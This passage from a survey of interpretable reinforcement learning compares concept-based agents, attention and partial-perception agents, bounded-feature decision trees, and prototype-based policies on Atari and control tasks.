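However, the results do not show that the agent always learned the intended concept. The overlap between the model's masks and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.91 for the object to be lifted but only 0.007 for a knob on the stove. CDE still outperformed the other methods on the knob task with these masks. It may have benefited from a mask of something nearby, or from exploring more.

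CDE is not a strict bottleneck either, because its policy uses whole embeddings, which can contain much more than the mask. The reconstructed mask shows where the agent locates the handle, but not what else influenced the movement.

### Learning what "left of" means

The right definition of a relation can depend on the game. *GRAIL*, the system that learns its valuation functions, uses "left of" as its main example. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the right at any depth. In Skiing, the player must pass between two flags, so the relevant point is midway between them, and the player must start steering before reaching it.

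GRAIL replaces BlendRL's hand-written functions for spatial relations with small neural networks. Each network takes only the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen, and outputs a truth value.

Training on reward alone might produce a function that helps the agent but does not match its name. GRAIL therefore uses a language model, either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, to write a generic Python version of each relation, called a proxy. During training, GRAIL evaluates the learned function and the proxy at 2,401 evenly spaced offsets and computes an alignment loss, the average cross-entropy between their values. If the proxy gives 0.9 at some offset, the loss there is 0.33 when the learned function also gives 0.9 and 2.08 when it gives 0.1. A function that swapped left and right would have a high loss.

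GRAIL adds this term to BlendRL's policy loss:

```
loss = BlendRL loss + c * (1 - a * t / T) * alignment loss
```

Here t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The pair c and a set the initial strength of the alignment and how quickly it fades, respectively. If c is 0.3 and a is 1, the weight is 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. The proxy guides the function early on, and reward has more influence later.

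Training has two stages because the agent cannot learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their relations mean. In the first stage, the researchers removed all enemies, switched off BlendRL's neural policy and gave rewards only for major goals. The table shows average scores over three training runs.

| Source of the spatial relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written functions | 3,683 | 983 |
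| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GPT-4o's proxies, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's proxies, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, the agent needed both the proxies and the reward. In Seaquest, the reward alone was nearly enough, which fits the looser meaning of "left of" in that game. In Skiing, GRAIL scored better than the unchanged proxies when they came from Claude (−5,021 against −5,388), but slightly worse when they came from GPT-4o (−5,253 against −5,171).

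For the second stage, the researchers froze the relations, brought back the enemies and trained a new neural policy alongside the rules. Higher scores no longer meant that the agent achieved more of its goals. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the child at the top only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for BlendRL with its hand-written functions. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest score, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers. GRAIL with GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per game.

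The hand-written functions are an imperfect standard. In Seaquest, BlendRL's function for "close to an enemy" gave nearly the same value wherever the enemy was. GRAIL instead learned a wide horizontal zone, which suits enemies that swim in from the sides.

Pursuing reward can also conflict with keeping a relation's intended meaning. In Kangaroo, the agent achieved more goals as its relations moved further from the proxies. Some of this movement was an improvement, because neither language model's version of "left of ladder" fitted the platforms. But when c was too low, "left of ladder" could become true near an unrelated ladder on another platform. "On ladder" became biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top brings a large reward. The alignment loss rises whether a relation has adapted usefully or lost its meaning, so a person has to tell the two apart another way,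 such as by plotting the truth values on a picture of the game.

### Concept leakage

A predicted concept can also contain information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose that g outputs 0.97 for "diver visible" when the diver is on the left and 0.92 when the diver is on the right. A person would read both as "yes", but f can use the difference to choose a direction. The value is then no longer the probability that a diver is visible. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) raises this objection in general form.

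*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage, task leakage, with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

```
I(predicted concept; target) > I(true concept; target)
```

The target is the correct class in image classification and could be the best action for an agent. Joint training makes this kind of leakage more likely because the reward also changes g, but it can occur even if g is trained first.

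Checking the accuracy of the concepts can miss this extra information, since "diver visible" would be right every time in the example above. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second predicts the target better, the predicted concepts contain information that the true ones lack. The test needs true labels, which for an agent would again have to come from a simulator or from people.

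Leakage can make corrections at run time harmful. If a person changes 0.92 to 1, the agent loses its cue about where the diver is. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts sometimes increased the errors of ordinary bottleneck models. Grupen ran a similar check on agents and found that replacing predicted concepts with the true ones lowered the reward slightly. Leakage may explain this, or f may have adapted to g's usual mistakes.

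One remedy is to pass on only the most likely answer, without its probability. LICORICE does this for all its discrete concepts. It also freezes g while f learns, so reward cannot directly change what the concepts mean. CartPole's four concepts are continuous, so small differences in their values can still carry extra information. Another remedy, the information bottleneck, penalises surplus information during training. In tests reported in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, it made corrections more effective.

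Some designs instead add an unnamed channel alongside the concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes several. The model is then less likely to misuse the named values, but a person cannot tell how much of a decision depended on those values.

GRAIL limits leakage in a simpler way, although the researchers do not present this as a remedy. Its function for "left of ladder" receives only the distance between the player and a ladder, so it cannot contain information about oxygen or enemies. The function can still acquire the wrong meaning, as it did in Kangaroo, but a person can inspect all its possible inputs in one picture, which is impossible for a predictor that receives the whole screen.

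### Who chooses the vocabulary

With these methods, people no longer write formulas for "left of" or "door open", but they still choose the agent's concepts. Ye and colleagues call this choice a separate problem and note that it can strongly affect performance, often for unclear reasons. Their list for DoorKey has no concept for holding the key. The instructions for GPT-4o give a key that is no longer on the grid the position (0, 0), so the policy has to use this position to detect that the agent has picked up the key. A reader who doesn't know this convention would misunderstand the value.

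GRAIL also starts from a fixed list of relations and rules that a language model wrote using BlendRL's method. OCAtari supplies the objects. GRAIL learns only spatial relations between two objects, so someone still has to define concepts such as "oxygen low". Methods such as *Prism* (2026) find concepts without labels, but a person then has to work out what each one means.

A language model can also generate the concept vocabulary, as GPT-4 did in CDE, but its list can omit relevant concepts, as a person's can. For the microwave, the list included only the door handle and no possible obstacles.

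## Agents that perceive only part of the input

GRAIL's learned relations are easy to check because they receive little input. Partial perception applies this idea to a whole image. If a person can see which small part of the frame a policy can use, they know what its decisions could have depended on, even though nobody has named any features. In Pong, an agent that only ever receives the right third of the screen cannot be following the opponent's paddle on the left.

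Most agents of this kind use attention, a mechanism that gives each part of the input a weight. Soft attention gives every part at least a tiny weight, whereas hard attention passes on some parts and discards the rest. Many agents apply attention to an encoded image, but an agent can also select patches of the raw image before encoding, as *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A person can conclude more from hard attention on raw pixels, but soft attention is easier to train because it works with ordinary gradient methods.

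### Queries for "what" and "where"

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an Atari agent with soft attention. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, turns each frame into a 27 by 20 grid of positions. Each position has two vectors: a key, which determines how much weight the position gets, and a value, which contains the information the agent receives from it.

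A second network, which has a memory of earlier steps, produces four query vectors. For each query, the agent computes:

```
score[i,j]  = query · key[i,j]
weight[i,j] = exp(score[i,j]) / sum of exp(score) over all positions
answer      = sum of weight[i,j] * value[i,j] over all positions
```

Each of the four answers is a weighted average of the values at all 540 positions. Together they contain 736 numbers, compared with 99,360 in the whole grid of values. The memory network receives only these answers about the current frame when it chooses an action.

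An average does not preserve where things were. Mott and colleagues therefore add the same 64 fixed numbers to the key and the value at each position. These numbers encode the row i and column j as wave patterns, for example cos(πui/27) × cos(πvj/20) for two frequencies u and v. The other eight numbers in a key describe the content of the image at that position, so the score has two parts:

```
score = query_what · content[i,j] + query_where · position[i,j]
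```

The agent can use the "what" part of the query to find a ghost and read its position from the answer, or use the "where" part to check a particular place and read its content. A person can compare the two parts of the score to tell whether the agent was looking for an object or checking a place. In the racing game Enduro, one query mostly tracked the player's car and the score display, while another covered the area just ahead of the car, whatever was there.

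The researchers call these watched places "trip wires". In Space Invaders, two trip wires moved with the player's ship, one on each side, and the agent dodged as soon as a bullet crossed one. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's attention ran along the paths the player might take next.

On 57 Atari games, the attention agent's median score was 407% on a scale where 0% is a random player's score and 100% is a human's. A neural agent without the bottleneck reached 285%. The results varied widely between games. In Seaquest, the attention agent scored 547% and the other agent 9%, but in Kangaroo the attention agent scored less than 1% and the other agent 179%.

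The queries depend on the agent's memory and not on the current frame. When Mott and colleagues replaced them with fixed queries, performance dropped in six of seven games. The exception was Seaquest, where enemies appear in a regular pattern.

### Ten patches and their positions

The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) uses hard attention on raw pixels. It shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into patches of 7 by 7 pixels, starting a new patch every four pixels. This gives 23 patches in each direction, or 529 in total, each with 147 colour values (7 × 7 × 3).

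The patches then vote on which of them matter. If X is the table of 529 patches with 147 values each, the votes are:

```
A        = softmax of each row of (X Wk)(X Wq)^T / sqrt(147)
votes[j] = sum of A[i,j] over all patches i
```

Wk and Wq are small learned matrices that each reduce a patch to four numbers. The softmax makes every row of A add up to 1, so each patch's row divides a total weight of 1 among all the patches, including itself. The agent adds up the weight each patch receives and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals. They cover at most 490 of the 9,216 pixels, or about 5%.

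The agent then discards the content of these patches as well and passes only the coordinates of their centres to the controller, a recurrent network with 16 units. The controller therefore chooses each action from 20 numbers and its memory.

Gradient methods cannot handle choosing the top ten, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of the parameters and moves towards those that score well. This was feasible because the agent has only 3,667 parameters, while the agents they compared it with had between 446,000 and 4.7 million.

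In CarRacing, where a car has to follow a winding track, the agent scored 914, and a score above 900 counts as solving the task. In DoomTakeCover, where the player dodges fireballs, it scored 1,125 against a threshold of 750. The selected patches were mostly on the edges of the road and on the fireballs. Patches with the most votes often contained the red and white markers at a bend, so the voting step had learned to recognise relevant content even though the controller never received that content.

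The researchers then changed the look of the tasks without retraining the agents. The table shows the scores in CarRacing. The world model agent first learns to compress and reconstruct frames, then uses the resulting embedding to choose its actions.

| Agent | Original | New colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-patch agent | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
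| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

In DoomTakeCover, higher walls, a new floor texture and a floating text box lowered the ten-patch agent's score to between 934 and 1,120, while the world model's score fell from 959 to below 250. Tang and colleagues concede that these changes suit attention-based methods, because none of them altered the objects that matter.

The agent failed under other changes. When the researchers added a second lane next to the real one, it crossed over and drove there. When they replaced the grass with online videos, it stopped and focused on a cat in the footage. With random noise in the background, its score dropped to −58.

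People still set the size and number of this agent's patches and decided that the patches' positions would be enough input for the controller. They did not have to name the road or the fireballs, but nobody can read the controller as a rule, because a coordinate in its input may refer to a road edge at one moment and a marker at the next.

### Choosing where to look next

Other agents receive only one region of the input at a time and have to decide which region to see next. Gilmour, Plotkin and Smith (2021), in *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games*, hid two thirds of the Pong screen. At each step, a neural network chose both a paddle movement and which third of the screen to see.

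The agent reached the maximum score of 21, although it needed longer to train than with a full view. Training it on the whole screen first made learning faster. In one test, Gilmour and colleagues divided the screen into left, middle and right thirds and counted the agent's choices:

| Third of the screen | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left, with the opponent's paddle | 525 | 27% |
| Middle | 370 | 19% |
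| Right, with the agent's paddle | 1,035 | 54% |

After hitting the ball, the agent usually followed it across the screen. These counts do not rule out the shortcut that SCoBots revealed, in which an agent steered by the opponent's paddle. This agent cannot see the opponent while it looks at the right third of the screen, but it looked at the left side in about a quarter of its choices. Because the network receives four frames at a time, an earlier frame may still show the left side after the agent has looked away.

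Sahni and Isbell (2021), in *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization*, used a much smaller window of 21 by 21 pixels in an 84-by-84 frame (6.25%). Their agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving enemies. One component moves the window, and another writes each glimpse into a memory map and predicts how unseen objects will move.

The reward for the component that moves the window is the prediction error inside it:

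```
reward = sum over pixels in the window of (actual - predicted)^2 / 2
```

It therefore learns to look where the memory is likely to be wrong. In a simpler grid world, it looked mostly at walls first, then at the agent, and finally at the enemies, moving on as each became predictable. The method needs no task reward, but Sahni and Isbell warn that it could keep looking forever at something random, such as a flickering television.

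With this window, the agent did better than agents that moved the window in other ways, but worse than one with a full view. Its decisions depend on the whole memory map, so the current glimpse alone does not show what influenced a move. Researchers can turn the map back into a readable picture of where the agent predicts everything to be, but the policy uses the map itself and may draw on information that the picture omits.

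### Masks that line up with the picture

To display soft attention, researchers usually stretch the small grid of weights over the frame. Pham and Cangelosi, in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), point out that this puts the highlights in the wrong place if the network's filters overlap. Suppose that a filter is L pixels wide and moves S pixels at a time across a picture W pixels wide. For the left edge of filter position m, counting from 0, their formula for the displacement becomes:

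```
displacement = m*S - m*S / (1 + (S - L)/W)
```

If W is 84, L is 8 and S is 4, there are 20 filter positions. The last begins at pixel 76, but stretching 20 cells over 84 pixels puts the left edge of its highlight at 79.8. An object at pixel 76 is therefore almost four pixels from its highlight, about twice the height of the ball in a Pong frame shrunk to this size. Because the filter positions overlap, up to four of them contain the same pixel, so one object can produce several highlights.

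The displacement disappears if S equals L, so Pham and Cangelosi begin their interpretable feature extractor with filters that do not overlap. These divide the picture into a 14 by 14 grid of blocks, each six by six pixels. A small network gives each block a weight, and the agent multiplies the block's features by that weight. Ordinary overlapping filters follow, because a network without them learns less well.

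Better alignment did little harm to their agent's performance. Its mean score over 57 Atari games was 944%, compared with 955% for a version with overlapping filters throughout, but its median was higher, at 157% compared with 146%. (The headings for these figures appear to be swapped in the published table.)

It is less certain whether seeing only part of the input makes an agent easier to understand. Pham and Cangelosi say that their masks are clear in all 57 games, and that the maps of Mott and colleagues are often shifted or hard to interpret, for example in Boxing and Ice Hockey. But they judged this by eye, and they acknowledge that there is no standard test of interpretability.

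*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) presents OCCAM, a method that detects moving objects and blanks out everything else before an ordinary neural agent receives the frame, so the agent does not choose which regions it sees. Unlike the object extractors in SCoBots and INSIGHT, OCCAM does not have to name the objects or list their coordinates, although it can use object categories if they are available.

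A person then knows that the blanked background cannot affect a move, but the mask does not show which of the remaining objects the agent used. In Pong, the opponent's paddle would remain visible because it moves, so the agent could still learn the shortcut. Like MOC, OCCAM assumes that important things move, so it may also miss important objects that stay still.

### Attention inside learned embeddings

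Several recent agents apply attention to embeddings instead of pixels. *FLEET* (2026) drives a simulated car with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole images. The agent summarises the camera's output in a small set of learned vectors, each with its own attention weights. One vector attends mostly to events near the car, where its attention forms two straight lines. Another attends to distant events, and two others combine both, which may help the agent estimate how the track curves.

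These descriptions come from attention maps summed over a whole race, with each map's brightness scaled separately. They show where a vector usually gets its information, but not which vector mattered most when the car turned at a particular bend.

*SegDAC* gives an agent one embedding for each outlined object and similarly shows how much attention each object receives. In a task where a robot places an apple in a bowl, the apple received about 50% of the attention of the critic, the network that estimates action values during training. This figure does not describe the attention of the policy that moves the robot.

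The embeddings also don't separate objects as cleanly as the outlines do. SegDAC builds each embedding from the encoded image patches that overlap an object's outline, and patches at the edge also contain parts of neighbouring objects. *Patch Policy* (2026), a method for controlling robots, uses a network designed to let every patch take in information from every other patch in the same frame. Ten patches selected after that step could contain information from anywhere in the picture.

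### How much a highlighted region proves

The same problem affects the agent of Mott and colleagues. According to the layer sizes in their appendix, each of the 540 grid positions encodes an area of 36 by 36 pixels in the current frame. The encoder also has a memory that passes information between neighbouring positions, which widens the area by 16 pixels for each step back in time. After 11 steps, a position in the middle of the screen could contain information from anywhere in the frame. A highlight on an empty spot may therefore reflect an enemy that was somewhere else a moment earlier.

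Soft weights can also mislead. Suppose the position of the ball has a score of 5 and the other 539 positions have a score of 0. The ball's weight is then 148 times as large as any other, and the map shows one bright spot on a dark screen. But the ball has only 22% of the total weight, and the dark area has the rest. If the ball's score is 10, its share rises to 98%.

Mott and colleagues tested whether agents relied on the dark areas by setting every weight below 10% of the largest to zero. In the example with a score of 5, that would remove everything except the ball. The trained agents played about as well as before in all four games tested: Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This is good evidence that they did not rely on the dark areas for most of their game score, though some individual moves may have changed. Mott and colleagues also found that some queries spread their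 attention widely, so their maps rule out very little.

*Gaze on the Prize* (2025) describes the attended region more simply, using five numbers that define a Gaussian, a smooth hill of weights. It trains the Gaussian by comparing how the agent's gaze affects the outcome. A person can easily draw this region on the frame, but a Gaussian never falls to exactly zero, so the person partly chooses where the edge goes.

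Even a perfectly sharp map shows only where information came from. The saliency maps that failed to reveal the Pong shortcut highlighted the ball and both paddles. An attention map that highlighted the same three objects would be just as ambiguous, because each answer in Mott and colleagues' agent consists of 184 numbers, most of them unnamed.

Attention weights may not even reflect the content of a region. *NAS-PO* (2026) reports that in models that answer questions about images, raw attention includes "sinks", places that attract weight regardless of what they show. To correct for this, the researchers use a grey image to find words in the answer that hardly depend on the picture, then subtract the average attention during those words before ranking the image patches. Nobody has shown that game-playing agents have the same sinks, but a similar check would take little effort.

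The defenders' best reply is to change the image and watch what the agent does. Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into Seaquest, coming from a side where none appeared at that point during training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the fish the agent attended to caused its actions, at least in that episode.

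They also blurred one small area at a time and measured how much the policy changed. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the sensitive areas matched one of the attention maps. This test works on the original pixels, so it can also detect information that has moved between grid positions.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, make such a test the training goal. They object that built-in attention requires a change to the agent's structure, so it cannot explain an agent that someone has already trained. Their method instead trains a separate network to produce a mask with two properties:

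```
policy(mask * frame) ≈ policy(frame)
the sum of the mask's values is as small as possible
```

If the agent acts the same way on the masked frame, the visible part was enough to produce the action. Like other post-hoc methods, this one does not restrict what the agent uses in normal play. The network that generates the mask also takes the whole frame as input, so the mask's shape could carry information about the parts it hides.

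An experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that this can happen with hard attention too. They trained a new agent with random noise in place of the grass. Its ten patches lay on the noise and never on the road, so a person looking at them would have concluded that the agent ignored the road. Yet it scored 577. Since every patch takes part in the vote, the choice of the top ten depends on the whole image, and the controller could probably locate the road from the places where no patch appeared. The score was 452 with five patches and 660 with 20, which fits this explanation.

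The controller receives only positions, so a person at least knows exactly which 20 numbers entered the decision. With the ordinary background, the patches also lay on features a driver would watch.

Gilmour and colleagues' agent avoids this problem because it must choose each region before seeing it, so the hidden part of the new frame cannot influence the choice or the move. A person can therefore confidently rule out anything in that hidden part as a cause of the move, as long as they also take the earlier frames into account. But the visible third usually contains several objects, and the network that interprets them is as opaque as any other.

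### A policy that sees only bounds

Partial perception can also produce a policy that a person can read completely, if the input already consists of named features. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) lets an agent ask about one feature at a time. The policy receives only a lower and an upper bound on each feature's value.

Suppose the single feature in Pong is dy, the difference in height between the ball and the paddle, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5 the two are level, and a smaller value means that the ball is higher. At the start of each decision, the policy knows only that dy lies between 0 and 1. It can either move the paddle or ask a question by choosing a fraction v of the current range:

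```
threshold = low + v * (high - low)
if dy <= threshold:  high = threshold
else:                low  = threshold
```

If dy is 0.3 and v is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 and the new bounds are 0 and 0.5. These bounds mean that the ball is not below the paddle, so the policy can move up. It could also test dy again with v = 0.5, which would compare dy with 0.25 and narrow the bounds to 0.25 and 0.5. After each move in the game, the bounds return to 0 and 1.

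The policy always starts with the same bounds, so its first test is always the same. Its next choice depends only on the result. This makes the policy equivalent to a decision tree, even if a neural network chooses the tests. To write out the tree, a program gives the network the initial, widest bounds and records its choice. If the choice is a test, the program repeats the process for each possible result. If it is a game action, that branch ends. The tree then replaces the network and makes exactly the same decisions, whereas a tree distilled by VIPER only approximates its teacher.

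The bounds after a move are always the same, so they contain no information about how good the new situation is. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second value function that receives all the features. This function is used only during training, and the finished tree does not need it. The agent also receives a small penalty for each question, which discourages large trees.

The researchers compared their method, CUSTARD, with VIPER on three small tasks. Both did almost perfectly in CartPole. In PrereqWorld, where the agent has to make items in the right order, two versions of VIPER produced trees with average depths of 5.7 and 6.0. The three versions of CUSTARD earned about the same reward with average depths of 3.9 to 4.3.

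The third task, PotholeWorld, is a road with potholes in two of its three lanes. VIPER scored about 46 out of 50, and CUSTARD between 45 and 49, depending on the learning algorithm. CUSTARD had a clearer advantage when tree depth was limited. A shallow tree cannot describe where all the potholes are, so CUSTARD learned to use the lane without potholes, although that lane gives 10% less reward for the same distance. VIPER still imitated a teacher whose route was too complicated for the tree.

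For any decision, a person can list the comparisons that led to it and be certain that no other feature affected it. None of the attention maps gives such a complete account. But the method requires a list of features with known limits, and PotholeWorld has just one feature, the car's position along the road. If the features were the 100,800 colour values of an Atari frame, the method would produce a pixel tree that nobody can read. If they were coordinates of an embedding, the tree would test conditions such as "coordinate 87 is above 0.4", and someone would still have to find out what coordinate 87 means.

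## Deciding by similarity to example situations

An agent can choose actions by comparing whole embeddings, so nobody has to name their coordinates. It stores a few example situations, called prototypes, and links each one to an action. The closer the current situation's embedding is to a prototype's, the more the agent favours that prototype's action. A person can then look at pictures of the current situation and the prototype side by side and read the decision as "turn left, because this situation resembles that one".

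### A wrapper around a trained agent

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, applied this idea to agents that someone has already trained. Many neural policies end with a simple step: an encoder turns the observation into an embedding z, and a weighted sum of the numbers in z gives each action. The Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) keeps the encoder, freezes it and replaces the weighted sum. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation, which works as follows:

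1. The frozen encoder turns the current observation into z.
2. For each prototype, a small projection network turns z into a new vector.
3. The prototype is itself an observation, and it passes through the same encoder and the same projection network.
4. PW-Net computes a similarity from the squared distance d² between the two vectors.
5. A fixed table of weights turns the similarities into actions.

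```
similarity = log((d^2 + 1) / (d^2 + epsilon))
action[i]  = sum of weight[i,j] * similarity[i,j]
             over the prototypes j of action i
```

Epsilon is a small number, such as 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. With this value, the similarity is 11.5 for two identical vectors, 0.69 if d² is 1, and 0.10 if d² is 10.

Only the projection networks learn, by distillation from the original agent. The new policy still contains that agent's encoder, which nobody can read.

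Suppose a racing car approaches a left-hand bend. Steering runs from −1 (fully left) to +1 (fully right). The distances in this example are invented.

| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.5 | 1.10 | −1 | steering −1.10 |
| Right turn | 4 | 0.22 | +1 | steering +0.22 |
| Accelerate | 2 | 0.41 | +1 | accelerator 0.41 |
| Brake | 9 | 0.11 | +1 | brake 0.11 |

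The steering command is −1.10 + 0.22 = −0.88, so the car turns sharply left while accelerating a little. A reader can check this sum and look at the four pictures. These similarities determine the action, so the explanation is not post-hoc.

Kenny and colleagues tested PW-Net on Car Racing, Pong, BipedalWalker and Lunar Lander, and concluded that it does not perform worse than the original agents. This holds for Car Racing, where Borzillo and colleagues list a score of 218.6 for PW-Net and 218.4 for the original. In Pong, PW-Net scored 10.7 and the original 11.9, a small but fairly clear loss. It chose the same action as the original in 89% of situations.

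### People choose the examples

PW-Net needs no named features, but people still have to select its prototypes and set its weights. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, the researchers defined examples of a left turn, a right turn, accelerating and braking in advance. This is much less work than writing relation functions for a game. It also requires different knowledge, since the person has to recognise a typical left turn without having to list what makes it one.

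Choosing examples is harder when no situation is typical of an action. In HumanoidStandup, the agent controls 17 joints to get a simulated body up from the floor. The agent receives a long list of numbers as input, and few people could pick the situation that best represents turning one particular joint.

When the inputs have names, people can write a prototype from scratch. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used PW-Net to manage a solar plant with a battery and a hydrogen store. Of its four prototypes, the one for selling power from the battery has a high electricity price, hardly any sunshine, a full battery and an empty hydrogen tank. Another, for charging, has a low price, plenty of sunshine and an empty battery.

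These prototypes are easy to understand, but they were not always enough to match the original agent's performance. In the most complete version of the task, with both kinds of storage and their running costs, PW-Net earned a reward of 7.4, compared with 12.4 for the original agent. In three simpler versions, the two earned similar rewards, with PW-Net slightly higher in one. Four obvious situations may be too few when the best use of the battery also depends on the state of the hydrogen store.

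### Learning examples from recordings

*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which appeared a year before PW-Net, finds its own prototypes. It is a post-hoc explanation method that learns from 30,000 recorded situations and the actions an agent took in them, and it needs no access to the agent's network or to the game.

Ragodos and colleagues distinguish visual similarity, where two frames look alike, from scenario similarity, where the agent takes the same action in both frames for similar reasons. In Super Mario Bros., for example, a hole in the ground and a green pipe look different, but Mario has to jump over both.

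ProtoX learns visual similarity first. For each frame, called the anchor, the training program selects three others. The frame "same" is close in time and has the same action, "other" is close in time but has a different action, and "far" comes from a distant part of the game. The encoder then minimises this loss, together with an ordinary loss for reconstructing frames:

```
  max(0, D(anchor, same) - D(anchor, other) + m1)
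+ max(0, D(anchor, same) - D(other, far)    + m2)
```

D is the squared distance between two embeddings. The first line is zero once "same" is closer to the anchor than "other" is, by at least the margin m1. The second line similarly pushes "other" and "far" apart.

The researchers then freeze the encoder and add one linear layer, which learns scenario similarity while ProtoX imitates the agent. A penalty keeps this layer close to preserving all distances, so it can move the pipe scenario closer to the hole scenario but can't completely rearrange the embedding.

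The prototypes start as adjustable vectors in this space. Every 25 rounds of training, the program replaces each one with the nearest recorded situation, so a person can look at every prototype as a real frame. The program also merges duplicates, which reduced 350 prototypes to 17 in one Mario level. To choose an action, ProtoX adds up the similarities to all the prototypes, using learned weights.

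The table shows how often ProtoX predicted the agent's action. A "flip point" is a moment when the agent switches to a different action. The ordinary network learned from the same recordings but does not use prototypes.

| Game | Prototypes | ProtoX, all frames | Ordinary network, all frames | ProtoX, flip points | Ordinary network, flip points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
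| Seaquest | 42 | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Mario 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Mario 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

Flip points are the harder test because consecutive frames look almost the same. In Pong, ProtoX's error rate was about three times as high at these points as it was overall. Ragodos and colleagues measured agreement with the agent, not the score ProtoX would get by playing the game itself.

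They also report that VIPER's decision trees agreed with the agent only 45% of the time in Pong and 31% in Seaquest. The researchers extracted the features for those trees themselves, and other teams' trees have played Pong well when given good object lists, so the low agreement is probably due to the features as much as to the trees.

### Selecting examples from an agent's embedding

Borzillo and colleagues adapted PW-Net to learn both its prototypes and their weights. Their version, Shared-PW-Net, has a pool of prototypes that several actions can share. It scored 219.4 in Car Racing and 13.0 in Pong, at least as high as the original agents' scores. One of its six prototypes counted towards both steering and accelerating, so a reader has to check the weights to interpret a match with that prototype.

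In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) first select prototypes from recordings of the agent's play, then keep them fixed while training an ordinary PW-Net around them.

For the selection, each recorded embedding is labeled with the agent's action. A small network, trained on a combination of two objectives, maps the embeddings to vectors of 50 numbers.

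The first is metric learning, which means learning a space where distance reflects some kind of similarity. Each action has a proxy, an adjustable vector that represents it. Training pulls situations with that action towards the proxy and pushes other situations away.

The second objective, manifold learning, assumes that the embeddings lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as the surface of the Earth has two dimensions but curves through three. The method approximates this surface with small flat pieces. It fits a three-dimensional piece to a situation and its nearest neighbours, then adds more neighbours as long as the piece still describes every point with at least 90% accuracy. Two situations count as similar if they lie close together on the same piece, and similarity falls faster with distance away from the piece than along it. Training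 then makes the distances between the new vectors match these similarities.

When training ends, the recorded situation nearest to each proxy becomes the prototype for that action. Vamshi and Yang expect this to avoid the problems of simple averages, which can be distorted by unusual situations or fall between two groups.

They compared the selected prototypes with those of the usual PW-Net in six tasks:

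| Task | Original agent | Usual PW-Net | Automatic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 |
| HumanoidStandup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |

Vamshi and Yang compared automatically selected prototypes with hand-picked ones only in Car Racing and Pong, and they copied PW-Net's scores for these tasks from Kenny and colleagues instead of running it again. In the other four tasks, they gave the standard PW-Net examples chosen by a simple rule. Most of the differences are small. The clear gain is in Pong, where the model with automatically selected prototypes even outperformed the agent it imitated, but part of that gain could come from differences between the two experiments.

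Baseline scores vary between research teams. In Car Racing, a PW-Net that learned its prototypes while learning to imitate the agent scored −10 in Vamshi and Yang's tests but 112 in Borzillo and colleagues' tests.

Selecting examples automatically still depends on human decisions about actions. For continuous controls, Vamshi and Yang label a situation by whichever control the agent used most strongly, ignoring the direction. They treat left and right as separate controls in Car Racing, but in BipedalWalker, bending and stretching a joint may receive the same label and so share one example.

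### Do the examples help people?

Kenny and colleagues report that people in their user study who were given PW-Net's explanations were better at judging when to trust the agent, and did better at the task, than people given standard explanations or none.

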